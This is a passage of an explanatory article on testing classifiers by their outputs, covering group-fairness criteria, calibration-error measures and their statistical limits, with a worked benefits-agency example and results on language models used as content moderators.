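# Testing classifiers for calibration and group fairness: measures, statistical limits and test design

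## What does it mean to test a classifier by its outputs?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns cases to categories. In the simplest form there are two categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will default, patients with and without a disease, or benefit claims with and without an error. Lenders, employers, courts and public agencies use classifiers to help decide whom to lend to, hire, detain or investigate. Testing a classifier by its outputs means comparing its predictions with what turned out to be true, over many cases, without examining its code, training data or internal parameters.

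Such tests mostly check calibration or group fairness. A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases with a prediction of 0.7 are positive. It is fair across groups, such as women and men, if it selects their members or makes mistakes about them at equal rates. Outsiders often have only the outputs to work with. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, pointed out that in many cases neither the formula behind a score nor its training data is public.

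### The record and the output property

Testing a classifier by its outputs starts with a table that has one row per case and four columns. The score is the classifier's output between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability that the label is positive. The decision is the yes or no from comparing the score with a fixed cut-off, called the threshold. The label is the recorded outcome that the classifier is meant to predict, and the tester treats it as the truth. The group is the attribute along which the tester compares people, such as sex, age band or ethnicity. The audit set consists of labelled rows that the developer did not use in training.

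The discussion uses one invented example throughout. A benefits agency uses a score to predict whether a claim contains an error, and investigates every claim that scores above 0.5. A positive label means that the claim contains an error. Groups A and B have 1,000 claims each. In group A, 750 claims score 0.2 and 250 score 0.6. In group B, 250 claims score 0.2 and 750 score 0.6. In both groups, exactly 20% of the claims that score 0.2 contain errors, as do exactly 60% of those that score 0.6. The example assumes that somebody later checked every claim, including those the agency did not investigate. An agency that checks only the claims its classifier flags has no labels for the rest and cannot compute most of the quantities below.

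An output property is one that depends only on the joint distribution of score, decision, label and group, meaning how often each combination of the four occurs in the population. In the benefits example, eight numbers fix this distribution. They are the shares of claims with each combination of group, score and label (error or no error). The decision adds no more numbers because it follows from the score. Hardt and colleagues call such properties "oblivious". *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, uses the slightly broader term "observational", which also allows the distribution to include the classifier's input features.

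Two classifiers that work quite differently inside but have the same joint distribution will get the same result on every test of an output property. This makes the tests widely applicable but also limits them. *Classification* notes that a difference in acceptance rates may come from a decision maker's spite or from an inequality that already existed in society, and that the distribution alone is not enough to tell which.

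An output property depends on the population as well as the classifier. The agency's program applies the same rule to every claim, yet it sends a quarter of group A's claims and three quarters of group B's to investigators. If one agency served only group A and another only group B, they could use identical software and measure very different error rates. A developer's test result from one country or year therefore may not hold in another.

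A single input usually cannot pass or fail such a test. Suppose a correct claim from group A scores 0.6 and goes to an investigator. The agency has made a mistake about this claimant, but the score implies that 40 in every 100 such claims are correct, which matches the 100 out of 250 in group A. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of the software-engineering research, notes that in ordinary software testing the oracle, the rule for judging an output right or wrong, typically needs only the output of a single input. For output properties, a single input is enough only at the extremes. For example, a score of exactly 0 implies no positives, so one positive label at that score refutes calibration.

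A different kind of fairness test changes one attribute of an input, such as the claimant's sex, and checks whether the output changes. It needs no labels, and its result applies to that pair of inputs. A test of an output property needs many records, and its result applies only to the records as a whole.

### The confusion matrix and its rates

Once the threshold has turned scores into decisions, every case falls into one of four categories. Claims that the agency investigates are true positives if they contain an error and false positives if they don't. Claims that it doesn't investigate are false negatives if they contain an error and true negatives if they don't. The confusion matrix is the table that shows the number of cases in each category. Here are the two matrices for the benefits example.

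| | A, error | A, no error | B, error | B, no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated (score 0.6) | 150 | 100 | 450 | 300 |
| Not investigated (score 0.2) | 150 | 600 | 50 | 200 |

Five rates summarise each matrix. They differ in what they count and, more treacherously, in what they divide by.

| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all claims that contain an error | 30% | 50% |
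| Selection rate (here, investigation rate) | share of all claims that the agency investigates | 25% | 75% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | share of investigated claims that contain an error | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of correct claims that the agency investigates | 14.3% | 60% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | share of claims with an error that the agency does not investigate | 50% | 10% |

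An investigator who looks only at the case files would see no difference between the groups, because six in ten investigations in each group turn up an error. A claimant who made no mistake would see a large difference, because about one in seven such claimants in group A is investigated, compared with three in five in group B. Both are describing the same 400 false positives, which the investigator divides by the number of investigations and the claimant by the number of correct claims.

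People often confuse these two divisions, and similar names add to the confusion. In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown (2002) surveys how meteorologists evaluate forecasts. Brown calls the share of yes-forecasts that were wrong (1 minus the PPV) the "false alarm ratio", and gives "false alarm rate" as a name for the FPR.

The effect of an error also depends on whether a positive label helps or harms the person who receives it. In lending or hiring, a positive outcome is usually welcome, and a false negative denies someone an opportunity. In the benefits example, a positive decision brings an investigation, so false positives burden innocent people. *Classification* calls this inversion a frequent source of confusion, so it helps to establish what a positive label means before reading a table of error rates.

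All the rates except the base rate also depend on the threshold. If the agency lowered its threshold to 0.1, it would investigate everybody, so the FPR would be 100% and the FNR zero in both groups. The scores and their calibration would not change.

### The group criteria and their three families

A group criterion requires some quantity to be equal across groups. Dozens exist, but the chapter *Classification* reduces them to three essentially different criteria: independence, separation and sufficiency. R denotes the score, D the decision (1 for yes), Y the label (1 for positive) and G the group.

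| Criterion | What it requires | Family | Benefits example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | equal selection rates, P(D=1 given G) | independence | violated: 25% and 75% |
| Equal opportunity | equal FNR, P(D=0 given Y=1, G) | separation, in part | violated: 50% and 10% |
| Equalized odds | equal FNR and equal FPR, P(D=1 given Y=0, G) | separation | violated: also 14.3% and 60% |
| Predictive parity | equal PPV, P(Y=1 given D=1, G) | sufficiency, in part | satisfied: 60% and 60% |
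| Calibration within groups | P(Y=1 given R=s, G) = s for every score s | sufficiency, slightly strengthened | satisfied at 0.2 and at 0.6 |

Independence means that the score, or the decision, has the same distribution in every group. It is easy to check because it doesn't use labels, but Hardt and colleagues point out that a perfect predictor can violate it. In the benefits example, a classifier that investigated every case with an error and no others would investigate 30% of group A and 50% of group B, and so would fail demographic parity. The criterion can also hold when groups are treated unequally. *Classification* gives the example of a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. Defenders of the criterion start from the premise that all groups have an equal claim to the good being distributed.

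Separation requires that, among people with the same label, the score or decision does not depend on group. For a yes-or-no decision this is called equalized odds. A perfect predictor always satisfies it, but so does an agency that investigates everybody, with an FPR of 100% in both groups, so passing the test means little without some measure of accuracy as well. Hardt and colleagues proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, for cases where the positive label is the desirable one. In lending, it requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group, but it requires nothing for those who would default. In the benefits example, protecting people who did nothing wrong means requiring equal false positive rates instead. The main worry about all these criteria is that they rely on the labels being accurate. If past investigators recorded errors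 more readily for one group than for the other, equal error rates measured against those records do not show that the classifier treats the groups fairly.

Sufficiency requires that the label not depend on the group once the score, or the decision, is known. Among claims scored 0.6, for example, the share with errors must be the same in every group. Calibration within groups also requires that share to be 60%. Suppose the agency's software printed 0.3 wherever it now prints 0.2, and 0.9 wherever it now prints 0.6. Sufficiency would still hold, since 60% of the claims scored 0.9 would contain errors in both groups, but calibration would fail. The confusion matrices would not change, because each new score is on the same side of the threshold as the one it replaces. A tester who has only the decisions therefore cannot check calibration.

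Classifiers often satisfy sufficiency without special effort. In the textbook chapter's example, a standard model (a random forest) trained to predict income from US census data produced scores that were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. This is expected when the inputs reveal group membership, directly or indirectly.

Criteria for scores are easily confused with criteria for decisions. Smola and Smola (2026) explain in *The Pokémon Theorem* that a score satisfies independence if selection rates are equal at every threshold, and separation if error rates are equal at every threshold. Equal rates at the one threshold in use are not enough to establish either. The two kinds of criteria differ more for sufficiency, because calibration within groups does not guarantee predictive parity. If half of group A's investigated claims scored 0.6 and half 0.9,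 while all of group B's scored 0.6, a calibrated score would give a PPV of 75% in group A and 60% in group B. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online tutorial, presents equal PPV as a consequence of equal calibration in binary classification, but this inference is safe only when the score takes two values. The score in the benefits example does, which is why both criteria hold there. The example's numbers are invented, but the families generally conflict when base rates differ, so other classifiers can also satisfy the sufficiency criteria and fail the others badly.

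### The vocabulary of hypothesis tests

The rates in the benefits example are exact because the 2,000 claims are the whole population. A real audit set is a sample, where even a classifier with identical error rates in both groups will show some gap. Hardt and colleagues set this problem aside because, for reasonably balanced groups and labels, a sample gives very accurate estimates of the few numbers involved. Estimates for small groups are less accurate. When the synthetic hiring data in *Group Fairness Metrics* are split by gender and test score, the top score band has only 22 non-binary applicants.

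A hypothesis test begins with a null hypothesis, a statement about the population that the tester retains unless the data would be too surprising if it were true. In a fairness audit, the null hypothesis is often that some rate is equal in both groups. The test's false-alarm rate, or significance level, is the probability that it reports a violation when the null hypothesis is true. Testers fix it in advance, commonly at 5%. It is different from the classifier's FPR, which meteorologists also call the false-alarm rate. Power is the probability that the test detects a violation of a stated size. It grows with the size of the violation and the amount of data, and a test with little power will usually miss a violation. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) considers the difference between the two groups' values of a metric and calculates the smallest sample,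 and the best division of it between the groups, that reaches the required power at a given significance level.

A confidence interval is the range of population values that are plausible given the sample. If the 700 correct claims in group A were a random sample from a much larger caseload, the observed FPR of 14.3% would have a 95% interval from about 12% to 17%. With 70 claims and the same observed rate, the interval would be roughly three times as wide.

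### Early history

Weather forecasters faced most of these questions first. In 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Tornadoes occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions. Finley predicted 28 of them and gave 72 false alarms, which is an FNR of 45% and a PPV of 28%.

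In the same year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce contributed a principle very close to the idea of an output property. He assumed that two forecasting methods are equally successful if, in the long run, they produce the same four joint frequencies of forecast and outcome. The index he derived is the true positive rate (1 minus the FNR) minus the FPR. It is 0.523 for Finley's forecasts and zero for those of anyone who never forecasts a tornado.

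Forecasts stated as probabilities needed a different measure. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score based on the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Ten rain forecasts scored 0.19, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. That forecaster would have been perfectly calibrated on those occasions, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone distinguish the wet occasions from the dry ones. Brier also grouped a series of 85 forecasts by stated probability, compared each group with the observed frequency of rain, and concluded that the forecaster should adjust the probability scale.

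From 1965 the US National Weather Service issued rain probabilities to the public nationwide, and *Probability forecasting in meteorology* describes the resulting body of evaluated forecasts as unique to the field. In *A general framework for forecast verification*, Murphy and Winkler (1987) based forecast verification on the joint distribution of forecasts and observations. Brown explains that they split this distribution in two ways. The first uses the frequency of the event given the forecast and how often each forecast occurs. The second uses the distribution of forecasts given the outcome and the base rate of the event. When group membership is added to each, the results are closely related to sufficiency and separation.

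Work on group fairness began separately. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, the tests that universities and employers used for selection came under public scrutiny, and psychologists began to define what made a test unfair. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the decade of work that followed. T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service called a test biased against a subgroup if predictions from a common regression line were consistently too high or too low for its members. Cleary compared admission test scores with college grades at three state-supported institutions and found little evidence of such bias, although larger studies later found that the same test overpredicted the grades of Black students.

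Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness lies in how a test is used rather than in the test itself. He proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in every group. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, now called equal opportunity, in 1973. Robert Linn described equal PPV that same year without recommending it, and Petersen and Novick considered what is now called equalized odds in 1976, also without endorsing it.

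The benefits example passes Cleary's and Linn's tests but fails Cole's and Thorndike's. It passes Cleary's because claims with the same score are equally likely to contain an error in either group, and Linn's because the same is true of claims chosen for investigation. It fails Cole's because the true positive rate is 50% in group A and 90% in group B. It fails Thorndike's because the ratio of investigations to actual errors differs between the groups. The agency investigates 250 claims in group A, where 300 contain errors, and 750 in group B, where 500 do.

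Research on such definitions seems to have stopped almost immediately after 1976. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this to competing notions of fairness that left little clarity about when to prefer one over another. Several of the participants had reached a similar view. Linn wrote that "values are implicit in the models" and that researchers should deal with them openly. Machine-learning researchers later arrived at many of the same criteria. Hardt and colleagues published equalized odds under that name in 2016. The same year, a public dispute broke out over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. One side pointed to unequal false positive rates and the other to calibration.

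## How is calibration error measured?

A classifier is calibrated if P(Y=1 given R=s) = s at every score s. Few real classifiers satisfy this exactly, so testers need to measure how far a classifier falls short. The gap at a score s is the distance between s and the true frequency of positives among cases scored s. The common measures of calibration error differ in how they combine these gaps.

One version of the benefits agency's software gives a score of 0.3 to claims of which 20% contain errors, and 0.9 to claims of which 60% do. The gaps between the score and the actual share of claims with errors are 0.1 and 0.3 in both groups.

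| Measure | How it combines the gaps | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ECE | average gap over all claims | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Squared ECE | average squared gap over all claims | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Maximum calibration error | largest gap at any score | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Unqualified, "expected calibration error" (ECE) usually means the absolute form. Some papers report the squared form, and others, such as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019), report its square root. The root is never below the absolute ECE (Gopalan and Hu, 2025, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*), and in group A it is 0.17. Published figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same form. The maximum calibration error depends on the score with the largest error, however rare that score is, so it is hard to estimate from a sample.

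Group B has the higher ECE because more of its claims are scored 0.9, even though a score of 0.9 is wrong by the same amount in both groups. A difference in ECE between groups therefore does not by itself show that the same score corresponds to different outcome rates in each.

### Binned ECE and the reliability diagram

If a classifier gives only two scores, a tester can count the positives at each. Most classifiers give many scores, and an audit set may contain only one record with a particular score, such as 0.6137. Testers therefore usually group neighbouring scores into intervals called bins, then compare each bin's average score with its proportion of positives. Suppose a newer version of the agency's software gives finer scores, and the agency has checked ten claims.

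| Bin | Scores | Labels | Mean score | Share with errors | Gap | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.30, 0.40 | 0, 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

The tester sorts the claims into bins, computes the mean score and the share of positives in each bin, and takes the distance between the two. The binned ECE is the average of these distances, weighted by the share of claims in each bin. Here it is 0.07 + 0.07 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.20.

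Other bins give very different results for the same ten claims. With two bins, split at 0.5, the binned ECE is 0.06. The five lower scores add up to 1.0 and one of those claims contains an error, so that bin has no gap. With ten bins of one claim each, the binned ECE rises to 0.35, because the tester now compares each score with a label of 0 or 1. A score of 0.6 then has a gap of at least 0.4, even if 0.6 is the true probability.

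A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with each bin's mean score on the horizontal axis and its share of positives on the vertical axis. If the score is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. Positives are more common than the score implies in bins above the diagonal and rarer in bins below it. In the example, the point for scores between 0.25 and 0.5 lies below the diagonal and the other three lie above it. With one to four claims per bin, these gaps are only weak evidence of miscalibration, so a useful diagram also shows how many records each bin holds.

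Many diagrams in machine learning instead show confidence on the horizontal axis and how often the classifier's chosen label was correct on the vertical axis. Confidence is the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chose. With two labels, the horizontal axis starts at 0.5, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. These diagrams can hide miscalibrated scores. Suppose equal numbers of claims are scored 0.2 and 0.8, and errors occur in 30% of the first group and 90% of the second. Every score is too low by 0.1. But the classifier's confidence is 0.8 for both groups, and it is right for 70% of the first and 90% of the second, which averages to 80%. The ECE computed from confidence is therefore zero.

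### Noise makes small samples look worse

Sampling noise creates gaps even when the score is perfect, and the binned ECE counts every gap as positive, so the noise does not average out. Its size is easy to work out for a perfectly calibrated score and n records in 15 equally filled bins. A label that is positive with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.16 when p is 0.2 or 0.8. Assume that the variance is 0.16 in every bin. Each bin holds n/15 records, so its share of positives scatters around its mean score with a standard deviation of sqrt(0.16 × 15/n). This scatter is roughly normal, and a normal variable lies on average sqrt(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from its mean. All the bins have the same weight and the same expected gap, so the expected binned ECE is

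sqrt(2/π) × sqrt(0.16 × 15/n).

When the true ECE is zero, noise alone produces an average measured ECE of 0.039 with 1,000 records and 0.087 with 200. An agency that checked 1,000 claims from group A and 200 from group B would therefore typically report more than twice as much calibration error for group B, only because its sample is smaller. Getting the noise below 0.01 would take about 15,300 records per group.

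The squared form has the same problem. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculated that when a perfectly calibrated score is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its squared binned ECE with K equal-width bins and n records averages almost exactly K/(6n), where 1/6 is the average variance of the labels. With 15 bins and 1,000 records, this is 0.0025, whose square root is 0.05.

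Debiased estimators subtract an estimate of the noise. Kumar and colleagues adopted one from meteorology that subtracts q(1 − q)/(m − 1) from each bin's squared gap, where q is the bin's share of positives and m is its number of records. With 1,000 records and 15 bins, noise adds about 0.0024 to each squared gap in the example above, and the correction removes about the same amount on average. The estimates for a calibrated score therefore average zero, and single estimates can be negative. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of records needed for a given relative accuracy grows in proportion to the square root of the number of bins with the correction, rather than to the number of bins itself. The proof applies to scores with a limited number of distinct values.

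### Wide bins hide errors

Debiasing does not correct for errors that cancel inside a bin, as happened among the five lowest-scored claims. For any choice of bins and any continuous score that takes each value for exactly one input, Kumar and colleagues constructed a population in which the binned calibration error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. In that population, the score is too low for half of each bin and too high for the other half. They also proved that, leaving sampling noise aside, binning never increases the calibration error.

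The effect appears with real classifiers too. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the confidence of an image classifier on 20,000 images and measured its calibration on another 25,000. The classifier had 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Its estimated calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins, a statistically significant difference.

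The number of bins is a compromise, because a few wide bins can average away errors that swing back and forth, while very many narrow bins hold too few outcomes each. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, calculated a number for forecasts of a continuous quantity, where the test is whether outcomes fall evenly across the predicted distribution. In the example, the errors swing back and forth 50 times across the range, and the tester has 5,000 outcomes. If the tester wants the probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss to add up to at most 10%, the formula allows up to 303 bins. To use the formula, the tester must state in advance how large an error the test must detect.

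For classifiers, Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived bounds on the total bias and the number of bins that minimises it. That number grows with the cube root of the sample size, so it only doubles when the sample is eight times as large. Chatterjee and Barber tried this and other rules on four pretrained classifiers that label Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. One bin for every 20 records gave estimates that were too high at every sample size. Ten bins worked well for only two of the classifiers, and the cube-root rule still left a visible error for two. The best number depends on how the true frequency varies with the score, which the tester is trying to find out. For this reason, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, criticise using 15 bins for every model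 and dataset.

Bins can have equal width, as in the ten-claim example, or hold equal numbers of records. Equal-width bins are easier to compare across datasets, but some may be almost empty. Equal-count bins spread the noise evenly, and *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found them generally less biased in simulations based on image classifiers. With either type, the estimate can depend heavily on where the bin edges fall. Gopalan and Hu describe a classifier that scores every negative case just below 0.5 and every positive case just above it, so its true ECE is almost 0.5. An even number of equal-width bins puts an edge at 0.5 and separates the negative and positive cases, while an odd number puts them in the same bin, where their errors cancel. The estimate therefore jumps between almost 0.5 and zero each time the tester adds a bin. A careful tester reports the type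 and number of bins and checks whether the result holds when either changes.

### Measuring how much a correction helps

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without bins. The method relies on the fact that replacing each score with the true frequency of positives at that score uses no new information about the cases and improves the scores only if they are miscalibrated. It splits the audit set into five parts, learns a correction to the scores from four and measures how much the correction helps on the fifth. It repeats this with each part held out in turn and averages the results.

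The best possible correction reduces squared error by exactly the squared ECE. For the absolute ECE, only the direction of the correction matters. Each held-out record contributes its score minus its label where the correction lowers the score, and its label minus its score where the correction raises it. For example, suppose 60% of claims scored 0.9 contain errors. If the correction lowers the score, each claim with an error contributes −0.1 and each claim without one contributes 0.9. The average is 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.30, which is the true gap. A correction in the wrong direction would give −0.30. If the score were calibrated, the average would be zero in either direction.

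A poor correction can therefore make V-ECE too low, but neither a poor correction nor noise can make it too high on average. Binned ECE, by contrast, is usually too high in small samples. A low V-ECE can mean that the score is well calibrated, or that the method had too little data to learn the right correction.

Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 two-class classifiers, with between 915 and 10,177 test records each. So that they would know the true calibration error, they modelled how the frequency of positives varied with each classifier's score and drew new labels from that model. For the squared ECE, V-ECE was the most accurate, tied with one of its variants. For the absolute ECE, a variant with a simpler correction was slightly more accurate than standard V-ECE, which tied with binned ECE using 15 equal-count bins. Most estimators that used the same records for fitting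 and measuring overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for V-ECE and its variants. The median V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true absolute error but only 37% of the true squared error. Many of the classifiers were well calibrated, with a median true ECE of 0.012, so the comparison is less informative about badly calibrated ones.

### Slope, intercept and the Brier score

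Older measures use fewer numbers and so need less data. The simplest is calibration-in-the-large, which compares the mean score with the base rate. For the ten checked claims these are 0.44 and 0.50, and the difference of 0.06 equals the binned ECE with a single bin. Scores that are too high for some people and too low for others can pass this check.

Calibration slope and intercept describe the shape of the error. They go back to a test that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958, according to Lee and colleagues. The tester fits a logistic regression of the labels on the score:

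log-odds of a positive label = a + b × log-odds of the score,

where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). A calibrated score has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, so that high ones should be lower and low ones higher. Many testers also fix the slope at 1 and fit the intercept alone, which shows whether the scores are too high or too low overall.

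For the software that prints 0.3 and 0.9, the slope is 0.59 and the intercept is −0.89 in both groups A and B, although the ECE is 0.15 in one and 0.25 in the other. Slope and intercept are therefore better for checking whether a score means the same thing in both groups, while ECE is better for measuring how far off the scores are for the people in each. The regression assumes a straight line, so if the true frequency fluctuates around that line, the slope and intercept can be perfect even though the score is miscalibrated.

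The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and label. (Brier's original version adds up both outcomes, which doubles it.) The Brier score equals the squared ECE plus refinement, which is the average variance of the labels among cases with the same score. Refinement is low when the scores separate positives from negatives well. Here is the split for three possible scores in group A.

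| Score | Squared ECE | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.6 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 or 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 for every claim | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The two scores with a Brier score of 0.21 have opposite problems. One separates the cases but is miscalibrated, and changing its outputs from 0.3 and 0.9 to 0.2 and 0.6 would fully correct it. The other is perfectly calibrated but gives every case the same value, like the weather forecaster who said 30% every time, so the agency would investigate nobody at a threshold of 0.5. Because a low ECE is good only if the score also separates the cases, testers should report it together with refinement or another measure of accuracy.

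### More than two classes

Suppose the agency's software classifies claims as correct, honest mistake or fraud, and gives one claim probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for those classes. Calibration can then mean at least three things.

| Form | What it requires in this example |
|---|---|
| Top-label | of all claims whose highest probability is 0.5, half belong to the class that has it |
| Per-class | of all claims with a fraud probability of 0.2, 20% are fraudulent, and likewise for every class and probability |
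| Full | of all claims with exactly the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% |

Full calibration implies both per-class and top-label calibration. Top-label calibration is the easiest to test, because it reduces the problem to two labels, right and wrong, so all the methods above apply. It became the standard in machine learning after 2017, when Chuan Guo and colleagues used it, with 15 bins, to show that the neural networks of the time were overconfident. But it covers only the class the classifier rates most likely. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. The patient needs the 10% to be right too, and only a per-class or full test checks it.

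Full calibration soon becomes impossible to test by binning as the number of classes grows. If every probability is rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible combinations for three classes and 92,378 for ten. V-ECE, which doesn't use bins, was the most accurate of five estimators on 168 classifiers with 3 to 26 classes, but its median estimate of the absolute error was only 72% of the true value.

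### When a language model is the classifier

A large language model produces text, so a tester who uses one as a classifier must decide what counts as the score. The tester can take the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and rescale them to add up to 1, or ask the model to state its confidence, for example on a scale from 1 to 10. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses that these scores are not interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly on the other. Users usually get only the text, and some companies do not release their models' word probabilities.

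*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured calibration error in content moderation, where a model decides whether to flag a text as harmful. It tested six general-purpose open models on the same set of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, drawn from seven public safety benchmarks. Hu computed expected calibration error (ECE) from the models' confidence, using ten equal-width bins for the label-word probabilities.

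| Model | ECE, label words | ECE, stated confidence | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.088 | 19% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.040 | 10% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.105 | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.086 | 15% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.166 | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.189 | 85% | 8% |

All six models were overconfident. Equal-count bins gave nearly the same values, and the 95% intervals for OLMo (0.105 to 0.153) and Llama (0.343 to 0.395) are far apart. The formula above gives about 0.03 for 1,400 records and ten equally filled bins, so noise explains little of these results, although it could account for much of OLMo's 0.040. OLMo missed more than half of the harmful items, which makes it another example of a well-calibrated model that is not a good classifier.

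Hu removed much of the overconfidence by dividing each model's log-odds by a single number, called a temperature, chosen to best fit half of the items. On the other half, ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, which corresponds to calibration slopes between 0.37 and 0.11. The correction changed none of the decisions, so OLMo missed as many harmful items as before.

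Hu also reports ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. For Llama it was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. These figures reflect Llama's tendency to flag almost everything more than they reflect its calibration. Suppose a model gives every text a score of 0.8, in a collection where 80% of the texts are harmful. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its overall ECE is zero. But it classifies all the harmful texts correctly and all the harmless ones incorrectly, so its ECE would be 0.2 on the harmful texts and 0.8 on the harmless ones. Calibration concerns how often the label is positive at a given score, so ECE computed separately for each label doesn't measure it.

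Guard models, which are language models trained for moderation, are somewhat better calibrated than general-purpose models. In Hu's comparison, four guard models had an average ECE of 0.13 on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, against 0.205 for the general-purpose models. Hongfu Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks in 2025 and found that they were also overconfident. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a guard model that estimates how probable a text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, and derives its score from the ratio. Its average ECE on held-out benchmarks was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, a guard model from another developer. Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, while the new model had a slightly higher F1 score, which combines PPV and the true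 positive rate, at a threshold of 0.5.

These numbers may not hold on a real platform, because they depend on the share of texts that are harmful. Half of Hu's items were harmful, and Lek and colleagues compute their score on the assumption that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If a classifier is calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, 90% of the items it scores at 0.9 are harmful. If only 5% of a platform's messages are harmful, and they otherwise resemble the test items, that figure falls to about 32%.

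Studies disagree on whether stated confidence or word probabilities are better calibrated. In Hu's tests, stated confidence had the lower ECE for all six models, but word probabilities were better at identifying which decisions were likely to be wrong. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in African languages and found a lower ECE for word probabilities (0.429) than for stated confidence (0.561). In English the two were about equal. Some of the disagreement may come from how calibration is measured. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the method can change which of the two looks better, even for identical answers.

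*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. It used the Brier score, which also rewards refinement, so its ranking does not isolate calibration.

The wording of the question also matters. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the balance between false alarms and misses reversed in 4 of 12 model-benchmark combinations, all involving Gemma or OLMo. A calibration result for a language model therefore applies to the model together with its prompt, and changing either calls for a new test.

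## Can a finite sample show that a score is calibrated?

Even a perfectly calibrated score has a positive binned ECE because of sampling noise, so a tester has to decide when a measured error is too large to be noise. In a hypothesis test of calibration, the null hypothesis is perfect calibration, and the alternative is a calibration error of at least some stated size, such as an ECE of 0.1.

Such a test is easy to build when the score takes only a few values. The version of the agency's software that prints 0.3 and 0.9 gives 250 of group A's claims a score of 0.9. If that score were calibrated, about 225 of those claims would contain errors, with a standard deviation of 4.7. The agency finds 150, which chance cannot plausibly explain. But many classifiers give almost every case its own score, so the tester rarely sees two labels for the same score. The conclusions a sample can support then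 depend on the tester's assumptions.

### Why no sample size is enough

Suppose the agency's newer software gives every claim a different score, and consider the claims that score close to 0.6. In a calibrated population, each of them has a 60% chance of containing an error. In a striped population, the scores around 0.6 fall into extremely thin, irregularly arranged stripes. In 60% of the stripes every claim contains an error, and in the other 40% none does. The true frequency of errors therefore jumps between 0 and 1 as the score changes, and the score is badly miscalibrated, with an ECE of 0.48.

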